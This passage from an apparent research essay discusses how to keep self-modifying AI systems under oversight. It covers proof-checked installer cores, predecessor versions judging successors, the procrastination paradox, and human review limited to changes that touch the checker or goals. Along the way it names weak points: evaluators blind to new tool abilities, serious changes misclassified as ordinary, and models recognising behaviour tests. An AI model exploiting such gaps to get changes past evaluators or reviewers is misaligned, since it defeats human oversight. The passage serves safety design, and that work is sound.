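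The system may also gain abilities that the evaluator was not designed to test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise safety tests that ask a language model how it would behave in an imagined situation. Such a test may reveal little about an agent that has tools and can carry out the behaviour. If a model acquires tools through self-modification, the test will still produce a score, but the score will be weaker evidence of how the model would act.

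Zhang and colleagues mention that the tasks could evolve along with the agents. Each new set of tasks would then change the checker, with the risks that the fixed evaluator was supposed to prevent. Designers can reduce these risks by keeping the old tests when they add new ones and checking that the new tests reject versions with known faults. They still have to decide who or what approves the new tests.

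### Proof for a small core

Proof could provide some of that approval. Soares and Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky, suggest reserving something close to formal verification for potentially dangerous self-modifications. In *New report* (2015), which announced *Vingean Reflection*, MIRI considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. More recently, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposed that a system's changes to itself should carry proofs, an idea she thinks is worth reconsidering because of progress in verification and language models.

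A suitable core might be the program that installs changes. Its designers could try to prove that it never installs a change without the evaluator's approval, that no ordinary change can alter the evaluator's files, and that restarting the system never restores a used error budget. These properties are much easier to specify than "the same goals". Soares and Fallenstein similarly contrast a military drone with an artificial general commanding a war. Modern techniques could verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general's freedom to invent strategies makes verifying its behaviour a different problem.

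People have to specify the core precisely and keep it small, and any change to it needs a new proof. The proof system also rests on assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on a proof system that reasons about a copy of itself. Proving the system sound from within required an extra assumption, which they reduced to a standard one from set theory. That assumption adds only a shared risk. A proved core could still correctly install a harmful change that the evaluator had approved.

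### Letting the previous version judge the next

A system can also keep its previous version running and use it to evaluate the new one. This takes relatively few resources, and the change under review cannot have damaged the old version. However, the old version may have to trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict, a difficulty familiar from the Löbian obstacle.

Trust without a good reason leads to what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Today's version leaves the button alone because it trusts tomorrow's version to press it. Tomorrow's version and every later one reason the same way, so no version ever presses the button, even though each approves a successor that appears to share its goal.

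The designers must also decide how long to keep the same checker. If each version checks only the next, any fault it misses becomes part of the next checker. If the first version checks all the others, small losses are less likely to accumulate unnoticed, but it becomes less able to analyze each new version and may share blind spots with later versions.

### Human review of the most serious changes

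People could review only the changes that affect the checker or the goals, and leave the rest to an automatic rule. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, go further, arguing that people and AI systems should conduct AI research together, from the first idea to the experiments. They consider this safer and more achievable than leaving AI to improve itself. Reviewing only the serious changes would take much less of people's time, which matters because review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

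Dividing changes by severity also makes the required error rate easier to meet. Suppose only 20 of every 1,000 accepted changes affect the checker or the goals. Keeping the chance of any error among those 20 below 5% requires an error rate of at most about 1 in 390 per change. If all 1,000 were equally dangerous, the rate would have to be at most about 1 in 19,500. But 20 changes are too few to show that the reviewers meet even the easier target. If all 20 turned out to be sound, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would still be about 14%.

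The division between serious and ordinary changes also has to be accurate, because a serious change classified as ordinary gets no human review. A change's stated purpose is a poor guide to its effects. The faulty log reader in SWE-bench did ordinary text processing, but its output determined which patches counted as correct. A safer method is to trace everything the checker runs or reads and send any change to those parts to a person. This means more reviews, since many changes to shared libraries will be harmless.

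This method helps little with changes to a model's weights. Any further training might alter the model's goals, and its judgement too if the model also serves as a checker, so every training run would need human review. Reviewers can examine the training code and data but cannot read the new goals from the weights. They would have to rely largely on tests of the new model's behaviour, which the model may be able to recognise as tests.
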